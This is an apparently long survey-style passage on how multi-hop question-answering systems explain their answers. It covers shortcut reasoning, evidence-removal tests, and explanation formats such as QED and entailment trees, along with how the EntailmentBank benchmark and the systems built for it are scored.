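Current language models know far more facts than XLNet did, so they often still have the information after a passage is removed. For example, *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered "Mike Medavoy" when asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, without being given any passage.

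Even when a model answers from memory, a correct answer does not imply that it combined the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actor Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted that year's Games. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together in training text, and that association alone could produce the answer. They estimated that 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

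To exclude the association, Yang and colleagues kept only queries whose starting name and answer never appeared together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents, and required models to answer without writing out the intermediate fact. When the connecting fact was a country, the best models combined facts they knew in about 80% of cases. When it was a year, as in the Johansson example, the figure was about 5%. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes research that found similar evidence inside models, in the form of "shortcut neurons" that encode a direct link between the first and last items in a chain of facts.

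Suppose a system answered the Johansson question by association and then searched for sources. It would find one passage giving her year of birth and another naming the host of the 1984 Games. Both would be accurate and relevant, and a reader would naturally assume the system had used the year to connect them.

Even when a model has the text, it can still rely on surface cues. Yun and colleagues describe a model that was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. It correctly answered "Hancock County" from a paragraph describing Greenfield as the county seat of Hancock County, Indiana. But when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. They conclude that the model had matched the word "county" in the question to the same word in the paragraph.

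Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measured how often such shortcuts are available to three recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They first gave each model a question with all its text. If the answer was right, they removed one marked piece of evidence at a time and asked again. They call their measure the behavioral necessity rate, or BNR:

BNR = average over correctly answered questions of (removals that stop the right answer / removals tried)

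If a model answers a two-hop question correctly but fails after one of the two removals, that question contributes 50%. As a control, the researchers also removed unrelated text of similar length. The table gives the averages for the three models, in percent. The last row shows results for a version of HotpotQA with added passages that form complete but incorrect chains.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all text | Accuracy after removing unrelated text | Accuracy after removing one piece of evidence | BNR |
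|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

On HotpotQA, the models still answered correctly after about five in six removals. A system that highlighted all the marked evidence would often show at least one piece the model didn't need. The effect was even greater on 81 questions from FRAMES, a dataset built from Wikipedia articles. The models answered about 98% of these correctly, and the BNR was only 6.6% to 8.1%.

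Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that shortcuts would fail. They gave the people and things in each chain fictional names, so memorized facts would not help, and split some facts into two statements that are both needed. They also added competing chains. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote the manuscript *Winter Letters*, which is in Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in West Museum. A system asked where the son's manuscript is must choose between two museums, and only the family relationship distinguishes them.

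On the rebuilt questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% correctly, so they could often combine facts when they had to. Their results on the original questions do not imply that they lack this ability. This makes a fragment harder to interpret, because the same model may combine facts for one question and take a shortcut for the next, and the highlighted passages would look equally good in both cases.

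A smaller experiment with 73 of the questions separates the effects of these changes. Rewriting the correct chain with fictional names and divided facts raised the BNR from 23.3% to 57.9%. Adding either of two kinds of competing chain raised it to about 86%, and adding both raised it to 91.3%. Memory probably explains much of the first increase, although the divided facts may also have contributed. The further increase suggests that, without competing chains, the models could often find the answer because it was the only candidate of the right type.

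Removing evidence has the same limit in 2026 as in 2020. Tao and colleagues state that BNR measures whether the model still answers correctly after a fact is removed, not whether it used that fact internally. A model might use a passage when it is present and rely on memory when it is absent. Most of their figures also come from a single run per condition.

Other recent tests measure accuracy on harder questions, which is weaker evidence about shortcuts. Yun and colleagues replaced the facts in MuSiQue questions with invented ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 59.1% to 50.9%. After they added misleading chains, it fell further, to 47.7% in one of the paper's tables and 44.3% in another. Some of the decline may come from reliance on memory, but invented facts that contradict a model's training data could also cause errors in a model that was combining them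 properly.

Gu and colleagues tested each step of their four-step questions separately. When models answered all four steps of a question correctly but did not write out their reasoning, they chose the right final answer only about 60% of the time. Writing out the reasoning raised this by about 22 percentage points. A model can therefore have the right facts and still combine them incorrectly, so a system can highlight perfect evidence beside a wrong answer. Dalvi and colleagues' model similarly chose the right facts about the dark room but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

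### When the model sees only the fragment

The second component of a selector model has only the fragment and its own knowledge to use, so selector models might seem to escape the argument. When the names are fictional, or the facts are invented like those in CRiT-QA, that knowledge does not help. The fragment then shows what the model used with more certainty than ordinary highlighting can.

Finding the right fragment does not show how the model used it. Suppose the selector passes two sentences to the second component, "The Cold War began in 1947" and "India became independent in 1947". The second component might answer "India" by matching the years, or because no other country appears. Both methods depend entirely on the fragment, so the fragment would get a good sufficiency score either way.

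Hiding the rest of the text may make the shortcut easier. The full text might mention other countries and other dates of independence, and a model would then have to use the year to choose among them. A good selector removes these passages because they are irrelevant to the answer. Tao and colleagues' results suggest such competitors matter, since the BNR rose by nearly 30 points when they added competing chains to questions that already had fictional names. A developer could check the second component by changing one of the dates and running the model again, but the evidence would then come from the experiment, not from the fragment shown to the user.

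### When the reader supplies the missing step

Readers often fill the gap without noticing it. Given the two sentences about 1947, most people will see that the dates match and accept "India". They don't need the system to write "India became independent in the year the Cold War began", which would make the explanation longer.

This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but the resulting argument is the reader's, not the model's. In the Dismore example, a person who saw the sentence about Greenfield beside one naming it as Dismore's birthplace would connect them through the town. The model had matched the word "county". Someone who credited it with the full inference would expect it to identify Dismore's birthplace too, but it could not.

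Readers are least able to supply the missing reasoning when the answer is wrong, because no valid step leads to it. Suppose a system is asked which museum holds the manuscript by Evan Hale's son, and it answers "West Museum" and highlights the sentence that places *Cedar Pages* there. The model may have mistaken the nephew for the son, attributed *Cedar Pages* to the wrong person, or simply chosen a museum. Such mistakes were common on the rebuilt questions, where 64% to 70% of each model's wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing chain. A developer who saw only the highlighted sentence would know that the answer was wrong and could guess at several causes, each needing a different correction.

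## Reasoning chains: what they state and when a step is valid

Researchers have developed several formats for reasoning chains, which differ in how much they add to a fragment.

### Linked sentences, relations and sub-questions

The simplest reasoning chains add only a conclusion to a rationale. In eQASC, a dataset of explanations for science questions, a chain consists of source sentences and a concluding sentence. *Learning to Explain* (2020), which introduced the dataset, calls a chain valid if the source sentences entail the conclusion. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) gives an example in which two sentences, "Differential heating of air produces wind" and "Wind is used for producing electricity", support the conclusion that people can harness differential heating of air to produce electricity. A rationale could consist of the same two sentences, but the chain adds the claim that together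 they entail the answer, and people can judge that claim.

Annotators often judge reasoning chains invalid. For eQASC, a program assembled 98,780 two-sentence chains for correct answers, and three annotators judged each one. By majority vote, only 26% were valid. *Best of Both Worlds* notes that 76% of the questions have at least one valid chain, while the best systems answer up to 90% correctly, and infers that explaining these answers is harder than finding them. Some of that gap must come from the program, because every question also comes with a supporting pair of facts chosen by people.

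*R4C* (2019) breaks the evidence into steps, each consisting of two entities and a verb phrase that relates them. In this format, the explanation for the earlier question about the Cold War would be ⟨the Cold War, began in, 1947⟩ and ⟨India, became independent in, 1947⟩. The verb phrase may use words that the source does not contain, so it shows how the system interpreted the text. The format doesn't state how the steps connect, so the reader still has to notice that both contain the same year.

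A question decomposition makes that connection explicit by dividing a question into smaller ones. StrategyQA, a dataset from 2021, uses decompositions for questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. One could ask when Aristotle lived, when the laptop was invented, and whether the invention came within his lifetime. The last question depends on the answers to the first two, so the reader can see that the argument is about dates. But a decomposition provides no premises until someone answers its questions, so there is no argument to check before then.

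### QED and the reasoning within one sentence

Even an answer that comes from a single sentence can depend on some reasoning. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, designed a format that shows this reasoning as a triple ⟨*s*, *e*, *a*⟩:

- *s* is one sentence from the passage that entails an answer, once the reader knows what its pronouns and other references stand for.
- *e* is a list of referential equalities. Each pairs a noun phrase in the question with one in the sentence that refers to the same thing. The list can be empty.
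- *a* is the answer as marked in the sentence. If the marked words are a pronoun such as "She", *a* also identifies the full name elsewhere in the passage.

In their example, the question is "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?" and *s* is the sentence that describes *Howl's Moving Castle* as a 2004 Japanese animated fantasy film "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki". The list *e* has one pair, which matches "the film howl's moving castle" in the question to "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence, and *a* is "Hayao Miyazaki".

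Replacing the paired phrases with X and the answer with ANSWER leaves an entailment pattern: if X is a film written and directed by ANSWER, then ANSWER wrote X. A program can extract this pattern from the triple, so the pattern is not a separate part of the explanation. The reader can then check separately whether the sentence is about the right thing and whether it implies the relation in the question.

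The same passage says that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel on which the film is based. If a system answered "Diana Wynne Jones" and highlighted that sentence, the sentence might look like good evidence, because it says that she wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*. To give the same answer in QED, the system would have to match "the film" in the question to "the novel" in the sentence, which would make the mistake easy to see.

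Matching references usually takes more than comparing words. In a sample of 100 referential equalities, only 12 paired identical phrases. For example, the answer to a question about the number of seats in the University of Michigan's stadium is in the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601." A reader who saw only that sentence could not tell that "Its" refers to the stadium.

Lamm and colleagues applied the format to Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia passages. They used items with a short answer in ordinary text and found that about 10% of these answers were wrong. Of the remaining items, 77% had a valid QED explanation, and the other 23% typically needed inference across several sentences. This split is somewhat uncertain, because pairs of annotators who classified the same 100 items agreed on 73.9% of them on average. The 77% also comes from a dataset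 in which one sentence usually contains the answer, and QED could not represent the Cold War example, which needs two sentences.

### Proofs and entailment trees

ProofWriter, a system from 2021, generates proofs for problems that state all their facts and rules in English. For example, given "Anne is kind" and "If someone is kind, then they are nice", a proof would apply the rule to the fact and conclude that Anne is nice. Each step identifies the rule and facts it uses, so a program can check it. But someone has to write down every rule in advance, and textbooks and encyclopedias leave many out.

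Entailment trees have a similar structure but use everyday statements and a looser standard of inference. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a tree as *T* = (*h*, *L*, *E*, *S*), where *h* is the hypothesis, *L* the facts taken from a collection of text, *E* the newly written intermediate conclusions and *S* the list of steps. Dalvi and colleagues call such a tree valid if every intermediate conclusion, and the hypothesis, follows from the statements directly below it.

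Their opening example explains why volcanic eruptions can kill plants. The tree below paraphrases the facts about ash and about plants.

```
Eruptions can cause plants to die. (hypothesis)
├── Eruptions block sunlight. (intermediate conclusion)
│   ├── Eruptions produce ash clouds. (fact)
│   └── Ash blocks sunlight. (fact)
└── Plants die without sunlight. (fact)
```

The two facts about ash entail "Eruptions block sunlight". That conclusion and the fact about plants then entail the hypothesis. With the facts numbered from top to bottom, the steps are

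*l*₁ ∧ *l*₂ ⇒ *e*₁

*e*₁ ∧ *l*₃ ⇒ *h*

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "entails".

A rationale could show the three facts but not the sentence "Eruptions block sunlight", unless a source contained it. A reader who doubts that sentence can check it against the facts about ash without thinking about plants. The tree also rules out other arguments for the same answer. For example, lava from eruptions kills plants too, but an argument based on lava would need a different tree.

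The definition of validity does not limit the size of a step, so a single step from all three facts to the hypothesis would also be valid. Dalvi and colleagues therefore told their annotators to make only one inference per step and to include everything a young child would need to know. As a result, a tree about why astronauts need oxygen includes the fact that a human is a kind of animal. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that such facts are hard for a search program to find because they have little in common with the hypothesis. A highlighted fragment would probably omit them for the same reason.

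Dalvi and colleagues compared their trees with several of the earlier formats:

| Dataset | How the facts support the answer | Average facts | States the order of steps | Size of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eQASC | One-step entailment | 2.0 | No | Coarse |
| HotpotQA and R4C | Informal | 2.4 | No | Coarse |
| StrategyQA | Deduction | 2.9 | Yes | Coarse |
| EntailmentBank | Entailment tree | 7.6 | Yes | Fine |

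The fact counts are not quite comparable because the 7.6 for EntailmentBank includes the hypothesis and intermediate conclusions, whereas the 2.0 for eQASC includes only the source sentences. The average EntailmentBank tree has 3.2 steps, each producing one conclusion, so it starts from about 4.4 facts, still more than twice as many as an eQASC chain.

### Six kinds of inference

Dalvi and colleagues sorted the 100 expert-written steps they examined into six kinds. Substitution, the first on their list, replaces one thing in a statement with another, often a general category with a member of it. For example, light reflects when it hits a reflective object, and a mirror is a kind of reflective object, so light reflects when it hits a mirror. Another common kind applies a rule to a case, as in the earlier example about rhinoceroses and horses. Further specification, or conjunction, combines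 details from two facts in one sentence.

The other three kinds are less common. One is inferring what class something belongs to from its properties, another is inferring a property that a thing inherits, and the last is working out the order of events in a process. These labels describe the intended form of a step, but a step with a familiar form can still be doubtful.

### Hard cases for validity

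In a deduction, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Entailment is a looser standard, so some steps that are valid by it will lead from true premises to a false conclusion. It can also be unclear whether a particular step meets the standard.

Entailment alone cannot separate useful steps from empty ones. Every statement entails itself, so a step that merely repeats one of its premises is deductively valid but explains nothing. Among the steps that Dalvi and colleagues judged invalid in a sample of machine-written trees, 41% had this fault. Some expert-written steps come close to it. One combines the fact that animals need warmth to survive as winter comes with the fact that thick fur can keep them warm, and concludes that thick fur can be used for keeping warm as winter comes. This adds little to the second fact except the season.

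Other steps are valid only with an unstated premise. "A suit of armor is made of iron" and "iron is a metal" do not entail that armor conducts electricity, but most adults will supply the fact that metals conduct, so whether the step is valid depends on the reader. A further 47% of the invalid steps in the machine-written sample had conclusions that did not follow from their premises. In these cases, the model had used information from elsewhere in its input without including it in the step.

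Even when people notice a gap, they may not agree on what is missing. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) examined political arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.218 to 0.753, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the groups with low agreement, annotators tended to agree that something was missing but not on whether it was a premise or the conclusion. Agreement varied mainly with who the annotators were. Political arguments are more contentious than school science, so agreement on entailment trees could well be better.

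General rules with exceptions cause a different problem. Asked whether cheese will melt in the fridge, Dalvi and colleagues' model produced a chain that they present as a good example. It concludes that the cheese will stay cold in the refrigerator, adds that "Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures", and concludes that the cheese will not melt. The same steps lead to a false conclusion for an ice cube, because a fridge is usually above freezing. People would typically accept the step for cheese and reject it for ice, although its form is the same. Learning a new fact can therefore invalidate such a step, which never happens in a deduction.

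Inferring a cause from its effect is risky for a similar reason. If the plants around a volcano have died, someone might conclude that it erupted, since eruptions can kill plants, but a drought would explain the dead plants equally well. How convincing the step is depends on which other causes the reader considers, and the chain does not list them. The EntailmentBank step about rhinoceroses also goes from effect to cause, but its conclusion is only that a shared ancestor is possible. This makes the step much safer but the conclusion weaker, and a hypothesis that states the cause as a fact would not follow from it.

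### Criteria for judging a step

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* that the field had long lacked a clear protocol for such judgments. They use the term "decomposition" for a set of premises that together support a hypothesis, which corresponds to one step of a tree. Their criteria, that premises be acceptable, relevant and sufficient, come from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments.

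An annotator scores each premise from 1 to 5 on three points: whether it is true, whether it is relevant to the conclusion, and whether it adds information that the other premises lack. The annotator then scores the whole decomposition from 1 to 5 for how completely it supports the conclusion. A list of questions limits this overall score. The table shows how the guidelines for science questions apply to the four hard cases.

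| Case | Would it count as a deduction? | Treatment in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A premise restates the conclusion | Yes | Overall score of at most 2 |
| A premise is missing | No | At most 4 if a ten-year-old would supply it, otherwise at most 3 |
| A rule has exceptions | Not unless the exceptions are ruled out | No deduction of points if the exceptions are extreme and do not bear on the question |
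| The step infers a cause from an effect | No | No specific rule, but at most 2 if the annotator considers it a logical error |

The overall score reflects both whether the premises are true and whether the step is valid. An argument that is perfect except for one false premise scores 3. The penny chain from the TeachMe example would lose points for its false premise about copper, even though its step is valid. A single score may suit someone deciding whether to accept an answer, but a developer needs to know which fault occurred, because correcting a belief will not repair a bad inference. The separate scores for each premise help to distinguish the two faults.

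Weir and colleagues used the protocol to build a dataset called RDTE, and they report that it is substantially more internally consistent than earlier datasets of this type. They gave the improvement as 9% in the preprint but left the figure out of the published abstract. Better consistency means that people who follow the guidelines give similar scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. The rule about repetition, for example, settles a disagreement by convention. What counts as sufficient also varies by subject, so the HotpotQA questions needed slightly different guidelines from the science questions.

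*TV-TREES* (2024) adapts these criteria to questions about video clips and expresses them in terms of information. It defines the information in a statement *x*, given other statements *y*, as

*I*(*x* | *y*) = −log *P*(*x* | *y*)

where *P*(*x* | *y*) is the probability that *x* is true if *y* is true. If the premises make a conclusion certain, its probability is 1 and the remaining information is 0. If they make it only 50% likely, the value is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. Each premise must also contribute distinct information, so relevance and redundancy become parts of one criterion. The formula expresses degrees of support more precisely than a five-point scale, but someone or something still has to estimate the probabilities. For the step from dead plants to an eruption, that means deciding how likely a drought was.

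### Is every step an unexplained jump?

A fragment leaves the reader to infer the answer from the evidence. A skeptic could object that a chain only splits this inference into smaller ones, three in a tree with three steps, and that no step explains why its own conclusion follows. Adding another premise doesn't solve this. If we added "If eruptions produce ash clouds and ash blocks sunlight, then eruptions block sunlight" to the volcano tree, the reader would still have to accept, without explanation, that the same conclusion follows from the three premises.

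An explanation can stop once the reader accepts a step without help, and people can check small steps one at a time. EntailmentBank's annotators did this, with a second person reviewing each step separately. In the dark-room example, a reader can reject the one bad inference without examining the rest of the tree. Checking individual steps also shows which parts of a faulty argument are sound. In the sample of 100 steps from imperfect machine-written trees, 30 were correct and another 13 were nearly correct. Dalvi and colleagues' interactive variant lets a reader who still finds a step too large ask for more detail.

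This reply is convincing when the steps are close to deductions. When they are only likely to hold, each added step increases the chance that the chain contains an error. If each step independently has a 95% chance of holding, a chain of three steps has about an 86% chance of holding throughout, and a chain of 17 steps, the longest in EntailmentBank, has about a 42% chance. A reader who approves each step separately could easily be too confident in the conclusion. Replacing one step that is 92% reliable with two that are each 95% reliable makes the argument easier to inspect but lowers its reliability to about 90%.

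## How entailment trees are built, generated and scored

In 2021 there was no dataset of multistep entailment trees for training or testing systems that write chains a reader can check step by step, so Dalvi and colleagues had people write the trees by hand.

### How people wrote the trees

The questions in EntailmentBank come from ARC, a set of 7,787 grade-school multiple-choice science questions. Dalvi and colleagues picked 1,840 at random and used only the correct answer to each, so every hypothesis in the dataset is meant to be true. Most of the facts come from WorldTree V2, an earlier collection of sentences about science and everyday knowledge.

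Three trained annotators, all graduate or undergraduate students, built the trees with a drag-and-drop tool. For each question, the tool listed the facts that two language models had ranked as most relevant. The annotator chose the facts that seemed necessary, combined some of them into intermediate conclusions, and worked upwards until a conclusion answered the question. If the list lacked a necessary fact, the annotator wrote it. A different annotator then reviewed each step. The process took about 20 minutes per question and about 600 paid hours in total.

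The finished trees contain 5,881 steps in total and average 3.2 steps and 7.6 nodes each. (The paper's introduction gives averages of 2.7 steps and 6.6 nodes, which do not fit these figures.) Half of the trees have one or two steps. Dalvi and colleagues set aside 340 trees for testing. Each question has a single expert tree, although the same facts can often be arranged in other valid ways.

### Three tasks and one line of text

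In each of the dataset's three tasks, the system receives the question, the correct answer and the hypothesis, and has to produce a tree. The tree is a post-hoc explanation because the system is given the answer. Task 1 supplies exactly the facts in the expert's tree. Task 2 mixes those facts with 15 to 20 irrelevant ones. In Task 3, the system has to find the facts in a collection of about 12,000 sentences.

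Dalvi and colleagues built a system called EntailmentWriter from T5, a language model that takes in one text and produces another. T5 can't draw a diagram, so the tree has to become a line of text. Each supplied fact has a label such as "sent2", each new conclusion has a label such as "int1", and the hypothesis is "hypot". The symbol "&" means "and", and "->" means "entails". The earlier tree about volcanic eruptions looks like this:

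```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

EntailmentWriter refers to existing facts by label, so it cannot misquote them, and it writes only the intermediate conclusions itself. But the notation does not guarantee that these conclusions follow from their premises, and the model predicts the whole tree at once, with no separate check on any step.

T5 can process only a limited amount of text, so in Task 3 a search program first selects 25 sentences. On average, these included 66.1% of the facts in the expert's tree. Some trees also need a fact about the situation in the question, such as "A ball rolls down a hill". Such facts are not in the collection, and EntailmentWriter could not add them.

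### How a program scores a tree

To compare a system's tree with the expert's, a program first has to decide which conclusions correspond. It lists the facts beneath each conclusion and pairs the conclusion with the expert conclusion whose facts overlap most, measured by intersection over union. Suppose a system's conclusion rests on facts 1 and 2. Its overlap with an expert conclusion that rests on facts 1, 2 and 3 is 2/3, and its overlap with one that rests on facts 2 and 4 is 1/3, so the program chooses the former. It then calculates three F1 scores:

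- **Leaves:** whether the two trees use the same facts.
- **Steps:** whether each step has exactly the same premises as the matching expert step.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** whether each conclusion has a similar meaning to the expert's. BLEURT, a model trained to rate the similarity of sentences, has to give the pair a score above 0.28.

A tree counts as fully correct only if all three scores are perfect.

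The step score checks only which statements a system combines. If the system draws a false conclusion from the right premises, only the BLEURT comparison can catch it. Dalvi and colleagues checked BLEURT against 300 pairs they had scored by hand. It accepted 88% of the good matches but also 20% of the bad ones.

### What the first system achieved

The table gives the 2021 system's results on the test questions, in percent. This version of T5 has 11 billion parameters.

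| Task | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Trees fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: expert's facts only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| 2: irrelevant facts added | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| 3: whole collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

The leaf score of 99.0 in Task 1 is unsurprising, since the system received only the right facts. The step score of 51.5 is more informative. Having the right facts was not enough for the system to combine them correctly, as we would expect from the argument against fragments, although some of the shortfall comes from the scoring.

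About four in five of the trees that the system got fully correct in Task 2 had only one step. A one-step tree has no intermediate conclusion, so the system only has to choose the facts and avoids the harder task of arranging them. It got 79.3% of the one-step trees fully correct, but only 17.9% of the two-step trees and none of the trees with five or more steps. Of the 253 test trees with at least two steps, it got only about 7% fully correct.

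Dalvi and colleagues also trained a version that receives no facts and writes every sentence itself. This version produced the earlier chain about cheese in the fridge. They tried it on questions from several subjects and judged about 35% of a sample of its trees valid and informative. About a quarter of the rest were valid but largely repeated the question and answer. Readers have no source to check the facts in these trees against.

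### Valid trees that score zero

The volcano example shows how a valid tree can fail. Suppose the expert had gone straight from the three facts to the hypothesis in one step, and the system wrote the two-step version instead:

| | Premises of each step |
|---|---|
| Expert | Eruptions produce ash clouds + ash blocks sunlight + plants die without sunlight |
| System, step 1 | Eruptions produce ash clouds + ash blocks sunlight |
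| System, step 2 | Eruptions block sunlight + plants die without sunlight |

Both trees use the same facts, so the leaf score is 100%. But neither of the system's steps has the same premises as the expert's single step, so the step score is 0% and the system's tree fails. The system's version is arguably better, because each step contains only one inference.

To estimate how often this happens, Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 randomly chosen Task 1 trees themselves and accepted 58%. The scoring program had accepted about 36% of the full test set. The text gives 35.6% and the results table 35.3%, and the higher figure seems to predate a correction to the program. With only 50 trees rated, the true figure for human acceptance could plausibly lie between about 44% and 71%.

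Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, made a cleaner comparison by having the program and three student raters score the same 100 test questions. For a smaller version of EntailmentWriter, the program accepted 35% of trees in Task 1 and 21% in Task 2, while the raters accepted 46% and 26%. The program therefore understates quality, but perhaps by 5 to 11 points rather than the 20 or so that the 2021 study suggested.

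Under either estimate, a system that wrote only valid trees would score below 100%. It would score about 76% if the program accepts 35 of every 46 valid trees, and about 61% on the 2021 figures. Both calculations assume that every tree the program accepts is valid.

### Where the trees go wrong

Dalvi and colleagues examined another 50 trees that the program had marked as imperfect. About half had missing or incorrect facts. One was meant to explain that mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide because it helps them find food. The tree left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so it could not connect animals with food. About a quarter of the 50 trees were actually valid.

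Roughly a fifth had the right facts but an invalid step. One of these is the earlier dark-room tree, whose conclusion was that the person outside can see the person inside. The system was given "no" as the correct answer, so its tree contradicted the answer it was supposed to explain.

In a few trees, the structure was right but a conclusion was wrong. In one generated tree, an intermediate conclusion should have been that longitudinal waves are also called compression waves, but the model wrote the hypothesis there and again at the end.

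Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, describe a related fault. EntailmentWriter was given the hypothesis that the next new moon will occur on June 30, and the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. From these premises it concluded that the next new moon will occur "28 days after June 2". Neither premise mentions June, so the model seems to have counted backwards from the date in the hypothesis.

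### Building the tree one step at a time

Hiding the hypothesis from the model would prevent this kind of borrowing, but the model would then tend to write valid steps that don't help prove the hypothesis. Three systems from 2022 tried to improve on EntailmentWriter by building the tree one step at a time.

IRGR, the system built by Ribeiro and colleagues, searches for facts again before every step. Each search uses the hypothesis and the step just written, so a new conclusion can lead to facts that have little in common with the hypothesis. Partway through, the first search also starts looking for facts similar to those it has already found. This helps with facts deep in a tree, which are the hardest to find. IRGR's first search found all the necessary facts for 44.7% of questions, compared with 34.7% for EntailmentWriter's search program.

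IRGR got 11.5% of Task 3 trees fully correct, compared with 2.9% for the much larger EntailmentWriter. It got 3.2% with neither change to the search and 8.2% with only the improved first search. In Tasks 1 and 2, where the system is given the facts, it did about as well as an EntailmentWriter of the same size, so its gain in Task 3 came from finding evidence, not from combining it better. It got no Task 3 tree with three or more steps fully correct.

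In METGEN, Hong and colleagues' system, a controller chooses two statements to combine, and a separate module writes a conclusion from those two alone. The modules are trained for three common kinds of inference: substitution, conjunction and applying a rule. METGEN can also work backwards from the hypothesis, taking one fact and writing the other premise needed.

Hong and colleagues had raters judge 100 steps from each system in Task 2. For EntailmentWriter, 38% of steps were valid and 17% relied on an unstated fact, compared with 70% and 2% for METGEN. Choosing which statements to combine was at least as important as writing good conclusions. When they replaced METGEN's controller with a simple rule based on sentence similarity, the share of fully correct Task 2 trees fell from 28.0% to 3.2%.

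NLProofS, from Yang and colleagues, lets the model see the hypothesis but adds a verifier, a second model that scores whether each step is valid. The verifier learned from the experts' steps and from spoiled copies of them. Some copies lacked a premise or had an irrelevant one swapped in, and in others the conclusion merely repeated a premise. NLProofS then searches through many possible steps for the tree with the highest score, where

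score of a conclusion = min(score of its step, scores of its premises)

and every supplied fact has a score of 1. Each step's score is the average of the verifier's score and the first model's own confidence. If a tree has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.6, the whole tree scores 0.6.

This rule is useful for choosing between trees, but the score would be a poor guide to how much a reader should trust a tree. The 17-step chain discussed earlier would score 0.95 because each step had a 95% chance of holding, but the chance that all 17 steps held was only about 42%.

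### How much of the improvement is real

The table shows the percentage of trees that each system got fully correct when all of them used T5-large, a version of T5 with about 0.7 billion parameters.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 33.5 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| IRGR | 32.1 | 21.8 | 11.5 |
| METGEN | 36.5 | 27.7 | 8.6 |
| NLProofS | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |

The comparison is still not entirely fair. IRGR used its own search program in Task 3, while the other three shared the one built for EntailmentWriter. METGEN had extra training data from Wikipedia and a small additional model as its controller. But METGEN only writes steps with two premises, so it fails on the 26% of test questions whose expert tree has a larger step.

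Half of NLProofS's 12.4-point gain over EntailmentWriter's published Task 2 score does not come from its design. When Yang and colleagues reimplemented EntailmentWriter's all-at-once method in their own code, it scored 27.1% instead of the published 20.9%. Generating one step at a time raised this to 31.8%, and adding verifier-guided search raised it to 33.3%, a gain no larger than the typical variation between runs.

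Yang and colleagues labelled 100 steps from each system by hand and found 43% valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for their stepwise system without the search, and 77% for the full NLProofS. The search clearly improved the validity of steps but barely changed the share of fully correct trees. A reader checking an argument would probably care more about the rise in valid steps than about whether the tree matches one expert's arrangement. However, the researchers rated their own system's output, and these are percentages of steps, not of whole trees.

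The main bottleneck was generating good steps. When Yang and colleagues added the expert's steps to the candidates that NLProofS chooses from, the share of fully correct trees on the development questions rose by 29 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from the scoring method, which measures agreement with the expert.

### Large language models

Yang and colleagues also gave a few example trees to GPT-3 and Codex, two very large language models of the time, and asked them to write whole trees. Both did substantially worse than NLProofS, which had been trained on more than a thousand trees.

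A limited search found no EntailmentBank score for any language model from 2025 or 2026. The 2022 results may therefore be a poor guide to what current models can do. A score based on matching one expert tree would also be a weak test of a model that often finds other valid trees.

The notation has remained in use. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) describes a system that prompts GPT-3.5 to write trees with the same "&" and "->" symbols. The root of each tree holds a placeholder instead of the answer, so the model arranges the facts before it has an answer. It therefore cannot work backwards from a known answer, as EntailmentWriter did with the new moon.

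Other recent work uses language models to check steps instead of writing them. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) tests a method called ARES, which classifies the steps of an existing chain as sound or erroneous. On one set of small trees, ARES had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for a language model simply asked to judge the steps. A checker like this could replace the verifier in NLProofS, but checking steps well doesn't show that a model can build a tree.

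In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test of tree building. They gave ten language models the introductions of 70 articles published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, along with points from the abstracts of the papers each introduction cites. Each model had to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to an article's main idea as a tree with a single root, adding unstated premises where needed.

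Unlike EntailmentBank, ARCHE requires the model to label each step as deduction, induction or abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a general pattern from cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for an observation. Each kind requires a particular pair of premises; a deduction, for example, needs one labelled as the rule and one labelled as the case.

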